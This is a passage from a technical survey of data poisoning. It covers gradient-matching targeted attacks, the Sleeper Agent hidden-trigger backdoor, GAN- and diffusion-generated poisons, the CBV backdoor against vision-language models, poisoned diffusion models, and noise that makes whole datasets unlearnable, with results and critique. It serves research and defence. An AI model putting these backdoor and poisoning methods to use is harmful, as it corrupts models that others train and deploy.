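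They also argue that longer poison gradients help the attack work on images the attacker hasn't seen. Another photograph of the same object should have a gradient similar to the target's, say (3, 4) plus some difference d. A step on the poisons also lowers the loss on this photograph, as long as d doesn't reverse the sign of the dot product. If the gradients of two sets of poisons point in the same direction, the set with the longer gradient lowers the loss more on every photograph where d is shorter than the target's gradient times the cosine, about 4.9 in the example. The argument covers only a single small step. It also shows only that longer gradients strengthen the attack on both known and unknown photographs, not why they should help more on the unknown ones.

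#### Tests on photographs of the target object

Like Aghakhani and colleagues, Chen and colleagues used photographs of rotating cars, about 100 of each of 20 cars. Ordinary gradient matching, when given one view of a car, generally worked only on views from similar angles. In the main tests, the attacker had ten views of a car and the victim had to classify the rest. The attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 within a bound of 16/255 and retrained the surrogate on the current poisons four times during crafting. The last row of the table is for 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 0.5% and a bound of 8/255. The table gives success rates on the unseen photographs for victims with the same architecture as the surrogate.

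| Network | Cosine only | Distance only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 30% | 75% | 76% |
| VGG11 | 75% | 77% | 84% |
| ResNet-18 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67% | 68% | 82% |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes | 48% | 17% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10, the product raised success by an average of 19.5 percentage points across the four networks. More than half of this came from the small convolutional network, where distance alone worked almost as well. Without that network, the average gain is about 11 points. Distance alone did badly on the ImageNet classes, so the product seems useful mainly because it works well in both settings.

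The cars varied mostly in angle. For a harder test, Chen and colleagues photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard from different viewpoints in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. They gave the attacker ten pictures of the object from each scene, and the attack succeeded on 55% of the remaining pictures. This is some evidence that targeted poisoning can work on real objects, but the test pictures came from the same two scenes as the attacker's. On the complete ImageNet, the success rates were 99% for a car and 100% for one of their own objects, but each was tested in only one trial.

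Cropping and flipping the known photographs of the target during crafting didn't make up for missing views. It lowered the attack's success, perhaps because the attacker used part of a limited budget on variations that a real camera wouldn't produce.

Matching length also helped when the attacker knew the exact target image. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, the product succeeded in 52% of trials against ResNet-18, compared with 45% for the cosine. Retraining the surrogate during crafting had improved the attack on cars, but here it lowered the product's success rate from 52% to 38%, a drop that Chen and colleagues do not explain.

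### Planting a trigger

Retraining came from *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022), an attack with a broader aim. It uses gradient matching to create a backdoor that makes a victim classify any image from one class, such as dogs, as another, such as cats, whenever the image carries a small coloured patch. Unlike the trigger in BadNets, the patch never appears in the training data, where someone checking the data might notice it.

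The attacker adds the patch to some dog images, labels them "cat", and computes their average gradient. The attacker then perturbs ordinary cat images until their gradient points in the same direction. The cosine loss is the same as before, but the desired gradient now represents a whole class of patched images.

That gradient turned out to be harder to imitate. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18, a budget of 1% and ε = 16/255, the basic method made victims misclassify only 34% of patched images. Even this required putting the patch in random positions, since keeping it in one corner gave 19%. Souri and colleagues made two changes:

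- They poisoned the images with the largest gradients on the clean surrogate, instead of choosing at random. These images have more influence on training, so choosing them partly compensates for the cosine's disregard of length. This raised success to 63%.
- They paused crafting four times to retrain the surrogate on the current poisons. The victim will train on poisoned data, and its gradients may differ from those of a clean network. Retraining without the choice of images raised success to 59%.

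Together, the two changes brought success to 85%. Success was 73% when the surrogate and victim were both MobileNet-V2, and 75% when both were VGG11. Accuracy on images without the patch hardly changed. With ResNet-18, victims misclassified about half of the patched images when the training data contained 100 poisons, and a quarter when it contained 50. Tightening the bound to 8/255 reduced success to 37%, even with all 500 poisons.

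On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 44% of patched images for ResNet-18 and 41% for MobileNet-V2. Without retraining, it succeeded on 22% for ResNet-18. Retraining an ImageNet network takes far longer than ordinary gradient matching, so the attacker loses much of the speed that made attacks on ImageNet practical.

Sleeper Agent can use poisons from classes other than the one the attacker wants patched images classified as. When Souri and colleagues chose the images with the largest gradients from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with a 1% budget and 67% with a 3% budget. It worked on nearly every patched image for some pairs of classes and on very few for others. Souri and colleagues note that some classes contain large objects, which can dominate the image even when the patch is present.

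*Checkerboard* (2026) describes a more recent backdoor that requires neither a surrogate network nor optimising each poison. The attacker calculates a trigger pattern from a formula based on the general statistics of natural images and adds it to images of the desired class. But this puts the trigger in the training data, and the attacker can't use an arbitrary patch as they can with Sleeper Agent.

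## Generator networks that produce poisoned points

Most of the attacks so far optimise each set of poisons separately, so an attacker with a new target has to start again. With a generator, the attacker does this work in advance by training a network to output poisons, adjusting its weights until the outputs do damage. The attacker can then run the network as often as they like. The generator in pGAN, a 2019 attack, turns 100 random numbers into an image of a digit with about 1.7 million multiplications, which is very little work for a modern computer.

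The bilevel problem remains, because training a generator still requires some signal about how its outputs affect the victim. TGDA trains its network with an implicit derivative, which is slow to compute. Other generators use signals that are faster to compute but only loosely related to the damage.

### An autoencoder trained by reward

In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed a generator as a faster alternative to their direct gradient method, which measures the effect of each pixel by trial. The generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds it. The attacker knows the victim's structure and exact weights. They train the autoencoder, give a normal image a wrong label, and repeat these steps:

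1. Update the trained victim once on the current poison.
2. Measure the updated victim's loss on a group of normal images, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the normal images' pixels.
3. Subtract the loss from the previous round. The difference serves as a reward.
4. Combine the reward with the gradient, and use the result to update the autoencoder.
5. Run the autoencoder to get the next poison, and stop when the loss has almost stopped rising.

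Each round takes one update of the victim, where the direct method needs one for every pixel.

Yang and colleagues argue that this computes the mixed second derivative implicitly, because first derivatives from the victim feed into another round of first derivatives in the autoencoder. However, combining these first derivatives doesn't produce the mixed derivative. The attacker needs to know how the loss on normal images changes when the poison's pixels change, and that effect passes through the victim's weight update. The gradient in step 2 measures how the loss changes when the normal images' own pixels change and the weights stay fixed.

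In the one-weight example, the two quantities have opposite signs. An update on the poison (2, −1) takes the weight from 1 to 0.4, and the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the poison's x is 0.3. The derivative with respect to the x of the normal point (1, 1) is (0.4 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.24. An attacker who applied −0.24 to the poison would reduce its x. Reducing x to 1.9 lowers the loss from 0.18 to 0.15, which makes the poison weaker.

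The reward would expose this mistake because it compares the losses caused by two successive poisons, which gives a rough estimate of the slope in the direction of the last move. That is enough to correct the direction when there is only one input, but with 784 pixels it shows whether the whole move helped, not which pixels were responsible. The method is therefore closer to guided trial and error than to gradient ascent. It may still be a good heuristic, since the gradient in step 2 shows which pixel patterns the poisoned victim is sensitive to, but Yang and colleagues don't compare the method with using the true derivative or the reward alone.

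#### Speed and damage

The victim on MNIST was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and a clean accuracy of 96.82%. On CIFAR-10 it was LeNet, an early convolutional network, with a clean accuracy of 71.20%. Each attack used one poison. The table gives the average time to make a poison and the lowest accuracy the victim reached, for different numbers of normal images in the group.

| Data | Normal images | Time, generator | Time, direct method | Accuracy, generator | Accuracy, direct method |
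|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 3.88 s | 345.85 s | 16.59% | 8.84% |
| MNIST | 100 | 3.41 s | 36.18 s | 17.03% | 9.64% |
| MNIST | 10 | 3.84 s | 4.18 s | 16.41% | 9.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 14.40 s | 3,447.8 s | 20.74% | 20.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 11.69 s | 580.70 s | 20.88% | 20.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12.56 s | 259.60 s | 23.40% | 20.81% |

With 1,000 normal images, the generator was 239 times faster on CIFAR-10 and did almost the same damage. On MNIST it was 89 times faster but did less damage.

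These ratios overstate the generator's speed advantage. The direct method takes much longer with a large group of normal images, but the size of the group hardly affects the damage. With ten normal images, it took 4.18 seconds on MNIST and did more damage than the generator with any group size. On CIFAR-10, it reached 20.81% in 260 seconds, about 18 times as long as the generator took to reach 20.74%. Eighteen is a fairer estimate of the advantage than 239. Even that figure compares the generator with an unnecessarily slow method, since the attacker could use automatic differentiation instead of testing every pixel. Yang and colleagues also train the autoencoder before the loop begins, and the reported times may not include that training.

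The accuracies are those of a trained model immediately after an update on a single point. They are relevant to a device that keeps learning from each input as it arrives, the kind of system Yang and colleagues had in mind, but they are weak evidence about ordinary training. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether a poison made for one network harms another.

Ramirez and colleagues overstate these results when they cite an "accuracy degradation" on MNIST of 91.1% for the direct method and 83.4% for the generator. They subtracted the final accuracies from 100, but the clean network was right only 96.82% of the time, so accuracy actually fell by 88.0 and 80.2 percentage points. The error would be much larger on CIFAR-10, where the same subtraction would give 79 points for a drop of about 50.

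#### A detector based on the loss

Yang and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the victim's owner records the loss on each incoming training point and counts a warning whenever the loss exceeds a threshold. After a set number of warnings, the owner measures accuracy on a validation set and either raises an alarm or resets the count. This takes little extra computation because training already calculates the loss.

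On MNIST, every poisoned point produced a clearly larger loss than any normal point. But those poisons had wrong labels, which tend to produce a large loss. A clean-label poison that the model already classifies correctly could stay below the detector's threshold. An owner who waited for several warnings would also miss a single poison, since it triggers only one.

### pGAN

*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) introduced pGAN, which takes detectability into account when training the generator. An ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator G, which turns random numbers z into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is genuine. Training them against each other makes the generated images increasingly realistic. pGAN adds a classifier C, which stands in for the victim and trains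 on a mixture of genuine points and poisons.

The objective has two terms:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

W = −( λ · E[ℓ(G(z))] + (1 − λ) · E[ℓ(x)] )

E denotes an average, x is a genuine point, ℓ is the classifier's loss, and λ is the share of poisons in the classifier's training data. V measures how well the discriminator separates poisons from genuine points of the class whose label they carry. W is the classifier's training loss with the sign reversed. The three networks then play the game

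min over G, max over D and C, of αV + (1 − α)W.

The discriminator is trained to detect generated images, and the classifier to label images correctly. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator accepts as real and the classifier mislabels, and α sets the balance between these two goals. At α = 1 pGAN is an ordinary GAN, and at α = 0 the generator is trained only to cause classification errors.

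For example, suppose the poisons are labelled 5 and λ is 0.45. The generator could produce a typical 5, with D = 0.5 and a classifier loss of 0.1, or an ambiguous digit that looks like both a 3 and a 5, with D = 0.2 and a loss of 2. At α = 0.9, the terms of the objective that depend on the generator sum to −0.63 for the typical 5 and −0.29 for the ambiguous digit. The generator is trained to minimise this sum, so training favours the typical 5. At α = 0.1, the sums are −0.11 and −0.83, so training favours the ambiguous digit.

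Only the first part of W, the loss on the poisons, depends on the generator, so the generator is trained on that part alone. The attacker wants to raise the loss on clean data, which this training never uses. The method assumes that a classifier trained to label these ambiguous digits as 5 will also start to misclassify genuine 3s. Training the generator needs only first derivatives, which avoids the computationally demanding part of the bilevel problem, but the objective doesn't guarantee that a poison with a high loss is harmful.

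#### How the training works

In each round, the attacker updates the discriminator and the classifier four times each and the generator once. A small λ makes the attack weak, because the poisons contribute little to W and the generator mostly learns to produce points that the discriminator classifies as genuine. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore set λ to 90% of the poisoned class's share of the data, even when the final attack would use far fewer poisons. Training an ordinary GAN can stop when the discriminator does no better than chance, but that test doesn't work for pGAN because its poisons are supposed to differ from genuine data.

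The attacker knows the victim's training data, features, loss function and model, and chooses the poisons' labels. The images are new, so no perturbation bound applies.

#### Results

The main experiments trained the victim on two classes at a time, with 500 images of each. In MNIST, the attacker replaced some of the genuine 5s with generated digits labelled 5. Before training, the defender removed outliers using detectors trained on trusted data, which discarded about 5% of genuine points. At α = 0.1, with poisons making up 40% of the training set, the victim's error in telling 3 from 5 rose from 2.5% to just over 12%. At that proportion, four out of every five images labelled 5 came from the generator. The attack did less damage when the victim had to tell sneakers from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

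The poisons were hard to filter out. When α was 0.1 or more, the detectors rejected a smaller share of the poisons than of the genuine digits, because the generator avoids the unusual shapes found in real handwriting. Some poisoned digits looked like a 3 but differed from genuine 5s only in the top stroke, and others looked like a 5 with some features of a 3. The poisoned ankle boots looked like high-top sneakers or low boots.

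Muñoz-González and colleagues compared pGAN with a label-flipping attack that relabels only the digits closest to the other class, which makes the poisoned points harder to detect. pGAN did more damage, and nearly all the errors it caused were 3s misclassified as 5s, whereas the label-flipping attack caused errors in both directions. The researchers expected ordinary label flipping to do more damage than pGAN when the defender used no filter.

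They also trained pGAN on 3s and 5s alone and attacked a victim model trained on 10,000 images of all ten digits. With 4% poisons, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. The attack is less efficient than it looks, because about a tenth of MNIST images are 5s, so 4% of the whole set is equivalent to around 40% of that class.

With poisons fixed at 20%, the gap between poisoned and clean victims narrowed steadily as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. The attack is therefore unlikely to greatly reduce the overall accuracy of a model trained on a large dataset.

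Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that an attacker without full knowledge could use a surrogate as pGAN's classifier and rely on the poisoned points transferring to the victim. Their experiments don't test this across architectures. The binary victims had the same layers as pGAN's classifier, and the ten-class victim differed only in its output layer.

#### Later GANs

DeepPoison, a 2021 attack that Ramirez and colleagues describe, has a generator and two discriminators, one that controls the size of the perturbation and one that imitates the victim model. Its highest success rate was 91.74% with 7% of the training data poisoned, in tests on public datasets that included Labeled Faces in the Wild. Zhao and colleagues list more specialised uses of generators, such as poisoning a grapevine image classifier and a cloud service recommender. They also list DeepConfuse, a 2019 autoencoder that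 perturbs a whole training set instead of making a limited number of poisons.

### Synthesising poisons by guided diffusion

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the network estimates the noise ε in the current image x_t, which also gives an estimate x̂ of the finished image.

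Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, use such a model to produce better starting points for attacks that already exist. Gradient matching usually begins with randomly chosen images, and Souri's earlier work on Sleeper Agent had shown that some images make much better poisons than others. A diffusion model can create suitable images instead of searching for them. Their method, guided diffusion poisoning, has three stages:

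1. Generate images of the poison class while steering the process towards a low poisoning loss.
2. Use the results as base images for gradient matching or Sleeper Agent, and perturb them within the usual bound.
3. Make more poisons than the budget allows, and keep those with the lowest poisoning loss.

The steering replaces the estimated noise with

ε + s · ∇L(x̂),

where the gradient is with respect to x_t and s sets the strength. The sampler subtracts this noise, so each step also moves the image in a direction that lowers L. L contains the loss of a pretrained classifier, which keeps the image recognisably in the poison class, and the gradient-matching loss of the chosen attack. Souri and colleagues give the second part very little weight, because strong guidance would spoil the image or push it towards the target's class. They also match each poison's gradient to the desired one separately,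 where the original attacks match the combined gradient.

The attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its weights. They also need a diffusion model for the kind of data the victim uses, and training one generally requires all or much of the training set. For these experiments, pretrained models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were already available.

#### What the perturbation bound now covers

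A bound of 16/255 normally keeps a poison close to a real photograph. Here it keeps the poison close to a generated image, but it doesn't limit how the attacker shapes that image beforehand. For example, the base images visibly pick up the target's colours. Whether the attack is clean-label therefore depends on the quality of the generated images.

Souri and colleagues tested whether the generated base images match their labels by asking people to sort 500 of them and 500 real CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes. People classified 96.8% of the base images and 93% of the real ones correctly. This is good evidence that the base images match their labels, although people did not see the finished poisons with the final perturbation added.

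#### Results with few poisons

The method helped most when the attacker had very few poisons. The table compares gradient matching from ordinary and generated base images. The victims were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch.

| Data | Poisons | ε (out of 255) | Ordinary base images | Generated base images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 16 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 16 | 20% | 70% |
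| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8 | 0% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 8 | 0% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 8 | 10% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 16 | 20% | 80% |

A hundred images are about 0.008% of ImageNet, roughly a sixth of the budget in the original gradient-matching experiments. Each rate is an average over only ten random pairs of target and poison class, so the individual figures are very uncertain. Still, the generated images did better in every comparison, including those with other attacks. On a six-layer network with 200 poisons and a bound of 32/255, they raised Bullseye Polytope's success from 20% to 60% and feature collision's from 10% to 30%. With 50 poisons on CIFAR-10, they raised the Sleeper Agent backdoor's success on patched images from 29% to 48%. The backdoor remained weak on ImageNet, where the generated images raised its success from 3.5% to 14% with 100 poisons.

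These comparisons don't isolate the diffusion model's contribution, because the new method also makes surplus poisons and discards the worst. Doing so could help with real photographs too, and crafting a surplus had already helped MetaPoison.

#### Transfer to other architectures

Souri and colleagues crafted poisons on ResNet-18 and tested them on other networks. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16/255, and include ResNet-18 for comparison.

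| Attack | Poisons | Victim | Ordinary base images | Generated base images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 50 | ResNet-18 | 20% | 70% |
| Targeted | 50 | ResNet-34 | 20% | 37.5% |
| Targeted | 100 | ResNet-34 | 35% | 52.5% |
| Targeted | 100 | MobileNet-V2 | 0% | 13.75% |
| Backdoor | 50 | ResNet-18 | 29% | 48% |
| Backdoor | 50 | ResNet-34 | 16% | 40% |
| Backdoor | 50 | VGG11 | 11% | 13% |
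| Backdoor | 50 | MobileNet-V2 | 9% | 13% |

Much of the improvement carried over to ResNet-34, a deeper version of the surrogate, but very little of the backdoor's improvement carried over to VGG11 or MobileNet-V2. Guidance uses the surrogate's gradients, so it may produce images that suit the surrogate and closely related architectures.

Using more surrogates gave mixed results. When Souri and colleagues crafted 50 backdoor poisons on six networks, two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, success rose from 13% to 19% on VGG11 and from 13% to 15% on MobileNet-V2, but fell from 48% to 24% on ResNet-18. All three architectures were among the surrogates, so the experiment didn't test transfer to an unfamiliar one.

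The method also loses the speed that was a generator's original advantage. Every base image needs its own guided run through the diffusion model, followed by the usual optimisation, and the attacker then discards some of the poisons. Souri and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation and ask whether a general text-to-image model could replace a diffusion model trained on data like the victim's.

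### Poisons for vision-language models

A general model seems to work for at least one kind of attack. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model, to poison vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them. The backdoor makes a model write "dog" where an image shows a person, but only if the image carries a trigger.

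The trigger is a faint noise pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any image. The attacker finds it by gradient steps on CLIP, a public model that measures how well an image matches a text, choosing the pattern that most weakens the match between images and their correct captions. To make a poison, the attacker then

1. takes a clean image with its correct caption and partly covers it with noise;
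2. removes the noise with the diffusion model, steering each step so that CLIP's representation of the image moves towards those of a triggered image and its text;
3. keeps the new pixels only in the region that matters most to a separate image classifier, and restores the original everywhere else.

The attacker doesn't optimise the poison further. Making one poison took 28.7 seconds on average, compared with 185 to 218 seconds for five earlier methods, so this attack recovers some of the speed that guided diffusion poisoning had lost.

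Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data of four models: LLaVA-v1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen-2.5-VL and InstructBLIP. When the models captioned images containing the trigger, the attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Results were similar for question answering. Poisoning 2% of LLaVA's training data still gave a success rate of about 60%. A standard score of caption quality on clean images fell by 1% to 8%.

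Earlier clean-label attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time in the captioning test. Sleeper Agent, for example, managed 8% to 10%. These attacks were designed for classifiers, and Guo and colleagues ran them with a limit on the perturbation. CBV has no such limit inside the chosen region, which may explain part of its advantage. The trigger explains less of the advantage, since CBV still succeeded 78% of the time with an ordinary patch.

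The attacker never uses the victim or any other vision-language model, so Guo and colleagues count all four results as transfer. Success was very similar across the four. However, LLaVA's image encoder is a CLIP model, like the surrogate, which makes that test much easier than one on a network that has nothing in common with the surrogate.

### Poisoned generators

In two recent attacks, the attacker distributes the generator itself. Developers increasingly use diffusion models to make extra training images, and an attacker can publish a diffusion model that generates poisoned ones. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a model whose images match the user's prompts and their labels, but whose images of one class contain a hidden trigger. A classifier trained on these images learns the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's dataset, but the victim must choose this particular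 model to generate training images.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) adds a time-based trigger that makes the diffusion model produce poisoned images without the attacker being present when the model runs. In experiments on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and one other dataset, classifiers trained on these images reliably acquired the backdoor. Making the classifiers mistake one chosen class for another is harder, and the paper suggests that the attacker may also need to add triggers to correctly labelled images of other classes.

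## Small changes to the whole training set

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controls 2.5% of the training images can lower a network's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Slightly changing every training image can leave the network less accurate than random guessing.

An attacker can realistically control the whole training set if they own the data. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, describe an organisation that agrees to release data for academic research but doesn't want the recipients to build a good model from it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, suggest that a social media company could make its users' photographs useless as training data for anyone who scrapes them. In both cases people must still be able to use the images, so the attack has to be clean-label.

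Attacks that make small changes to every training image also aim to degrade accuracy and involve the same bilevel problem, but each batch has no clean images to outweigh the poisons.

### DeepConfuse

DeepConfuse, an attack by Feng and colleagues, trains an autoencoder-like generator that takes each training image x and outputs noise g(x) to add to it. The generator's last layer multiplies ε by a function with values between −1 and 1, so the noise can't exceed ε in size.

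The attacker wants generator weights ξ that give a classifier trained on the noisy images x + g(x) the highest possible loss on clean images.

The obvious method is to alternate, updating a surrogate classifier once on noisy images and then updating the generator once to raise the classifier's loss on clean ones. Feng and colleagues report that neither network converges this way, though they don't explain why. A likely reason is that the generator changes after every update, so the classifier's weights reflect noise from many different generators. The objective concerns a classifier that has trained on one generator's noise throughout. Their solution comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers steady the training by keeping a separate copy of a network that changes less often:

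1. Start a new classifier from random weights and hold the generator fixed.
2. Train the classifier on noisy images, recording its weights θᵢ and the batch at every update.
3. Return to each recorded state in turn and simulate one update with the current generator: θ′ = θᵢ − η ∇θ ℓ(xᵢ + g(xᵢ), yᵢ; θᵢ).
4. Compute the loss of θ′ on clean images, and move ξ one step in the direction that raises it.
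5. After the last recorded state, discard the classifier and go back to step 1. Feng and colleagues ran 500 of these rounds.

The clean images in step 4 carry no noise, so ξ affects their loss only through θ′. The derivative is the one-step formula for a poison, extended by the chain rule to include the derivative of the noise with respect to the generator's weights. Each step accounts only for the next update, but the recorded states cover every stage of training, as MetaPoison's surrogates later did.

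Recording all those weights takes a lot of memory, so Feng and colleagues also give a version with two copies of the generator. One copy stays fixed during each round and makes the noise that the classifier trains on. The other updates alongside the classifier and replaces the fixed copy when the round ends.

The table shows test accuracy on clean images, averaged over ten runs. The ImageNet task was to tell bulbuls (a kind of bird) from jellyfish.

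| Data | ε | Trained on clean images | Trained on noisy images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (about 76/255) | 99.32% | 0.25% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 (about 8/255) | 77.28% | 28.77% | 10% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 (about 26/255) | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |

The bound on MNIST is very loose, and accuracy dropped suddenly only once ε passed 0.15. The ImageNet figure is imprecise because the test set had 100 images and the standard deviation between runs was 11 points. The CIFAR-10 result is the most informative of the three, since its bound matches the one most later work uses.

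Random guessing among ten digits would give an accuracy of about 10%, so a victim model with 0.25% accuracy is systematically wrong. The attacker can also choose the errors. Feng and colleagues trained a generator to make victim models classify each digit as the next one up, and this worked on 79.7% of test digits.

### Computing the noise by gradient

Three attacks from 2021 dispense with the generator and adjust the noise on the images directly. They use quite different objectives.

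#### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, a different group from MetaPoison's, lower the training loss instead of raising the test loss. Their attacker solves

min over θ and δ of the average of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The reasoning is that an image with almost no loss has almost no gradient, so a victim learns almost nothing from it. The attacker trains a surrogate on the noisy images for ten updates, then adjusts the noise on every image with 20 small steps that reduce the loss. These two stages repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images. Both stages reduce the same loss, which avoids the conflict between attacker and victim that makes the usual bilevel problem hard. On CIFAR-10, crafting the noise takes about 60% as long as an ordinary training run.

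ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.77% to 19.93% with ε = 8/255. A simpler version, which adds the same noise pattern to every image in a class, lowered it to 16.42%. Shared noise takes less time to compute, but anyone who obtains one clean original can work out the pattern and subtract it from the whole class.

The noise also works on part of a dataset if that part is a whole class. When Huang and colleagues altered only the birds in CIFAR-10, the trained networks misclassified birds but classified other images normally. They then altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The trained network recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. However, it could still be used to tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same one of those 50 people, because it had learned good facial features from the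 thousands of people whose pictures were clean.

#### Adversarial examples as poisons

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a trained network misclassifies it. Attackers normally use these after training, but Fowl and colleagues put them in the training set with their original labels. The attacker trains a network on clean data, fixes its weights θ\*, and maximises the loss ℓ(x + δ, y; θ\*) for each image with 250 gradient steps. This objective doesn't involve the victim's training, so the attacker has no bilevel problem to solve. In a class-targeted version, the attacker chooses a wrong class for each true class and perturbs every image in the true class towards the wrong one.

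Adversarial examples did more damage than the methods designed for poisoning. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, ResNet-18 scored 6.25% after training on them, compared with 19.85% for error-minimising noise, 31.10% for DeepConfuse, 53.67% for a form of gradient matching adapted to this goal, and 90.52% for random noise.

On the full ImageNet, the class-targeted version cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the basic version cut it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suspect the basic version pushes images from many classes towards the same few classes, so the added features predict the label poorly.

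Huang and colleagues had tried loss-maximising noise on individual images a few months earlier and found that it did not prevent learning. Both groups used ResNet-18 and the same bound, but Huang and colleagues took 20 gradient steps, while Fowl and colleagues took 250 and also applied augmentation while crafting. Neither group isolated why their results differed.

#### Neural tangent generalisation attacks

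Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, keep the original objective of maximising the loss on clean validation images, but replace the victim's training with a formula from the theory of infinitely wide networks. For such networks, a fixed function k(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, describes the whole course of training. The kernel is the dot product between the gradients of the network's output for images x and x′, averaged over random starting weights. It therefore measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for the other.

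Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training images, K_v the table between validation and training images, and Y the training labels. After training for time t, the average prediction on the validation images is

K_v K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y.

With one training image x, one validation image v and the label 1, this becomes

(k(v, x) / k(x, x)) · (1 − e^(−η k(x, x) t)).

If k(x, x) = 1 and k(v, x) = 0.5, the prediction for v starts at 0 and rises towards 0.5. If an attacker perturbs x so that k(v, x) drops to 0.1, the prediction never exceeds 0.1, however long training lasts. With many images, the attacker differentiates the formula with respect to all the pixels and takes ten clipped steps, without training a network or backpropagating through its updates.

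Inverting K for tens of thousands of images is impractical, so Yuan and Wu split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and attack each block separately. Larger blocks make the attack much stronger. A ResNet-18 victim kept 89.78% accuracy with one image per block, but only 80.34% with blocks of 100 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000, so the perturbations do most of their damage in combination.

The attacker also has to choose t, the training time assumed when computing the noise. Noise computed for unlimited training time barely worked, because victims usually stop training early. Crafting the noise for CIFAR-10 took about five hours, compared with five to seven days for DeepConfuse.

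### Transfer to other architectures

Noise over the whole training set transfers much better than most of the targeted poisons described so far. Feng and colleagues used a small convolutional network to make noise for MNIST, then trained other classifiers on the noisy data. Wider and narrower versions of the network did badly, and so did a support vector machine and a random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees. A random forest shares no layers or gradients with the surrogate, so the noise must contain something that very different methods can all learn. They also found that the noise worked against VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 and the two ImageNet classes.

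The table gives victims' accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Without noise, these victims scored between 91% and 95%. The DeepConfuse row comes from a rerun by Yuan and Wu.

| Noise | Surrogate | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | small convolutional network | 41.10% | 54.99% | – |
| Error-minimising | ResNet-18 | 19.93% | 20.25% | 29.00% (VGG-11) |
| Adversarial examples | ResNet-18 | 6.25% | 7.16% | 10.98% (VGG19) |
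| Neural tangent | infinitely wide convolutional network | 33.29% | 37.79% | – |

The two attacks crafted on ResNet-18 worked about equally well on DenseNet-121, and on VGG accuracy was less than 10 points higher. Adversarial examples also held GoogLeNet to 7.03% accuracy and MobileNet-V2 to 6.11%. The perturbation bound mattered more than the architecture. At 4/255, accuracy across the five networks that Fowl and colleagues tested ranged from 34% to 53% for the basic attack and from 21% to 28% for the class-targeted one.

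Yuan and Wu's surrogates had less in common with their victims. A surrogate with only fully connected layers, which ignore the two-dimensional arrangement of pixels, still produced noise that reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to about 37%. The neural tangent figures in the table are the best of six settings of t, but any t from 1 to 64 gave ResNet-18 an accuracy between 33% and 35%, so an attacker would not need to choose t precisely. An older attack that fixes a set of bad weights in advance, as Gradient Cancelling does, left ResNet-18's accuracy at about 90%.

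The two-class ImageNet results are less consistent. In Yuan and Wu's rerun, DeepConfuse left every victim's accuracy above 90%, including that of a network with the surrogate's architecture, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported 54.2%. The two teams used different networks, and Yuan and Wu stopped training early to prevent overfitting, which may have limited how much of the noise their victims learned. Their own attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 99.8% to 76.4% and DenseNet-121's from 98.4% to 72.8%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

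Error-minimising noise can transfer from one dataset to another. Huang and colleagues computed shared patterns on ImageNet classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10, such as airliners for aeroplanes, and added them to CIFAR-10. The accuracy of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 fell to around 10%. An owner could therefore prepare the noise on public images, without the rest of the victim's data.

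### The noise as a shortcut

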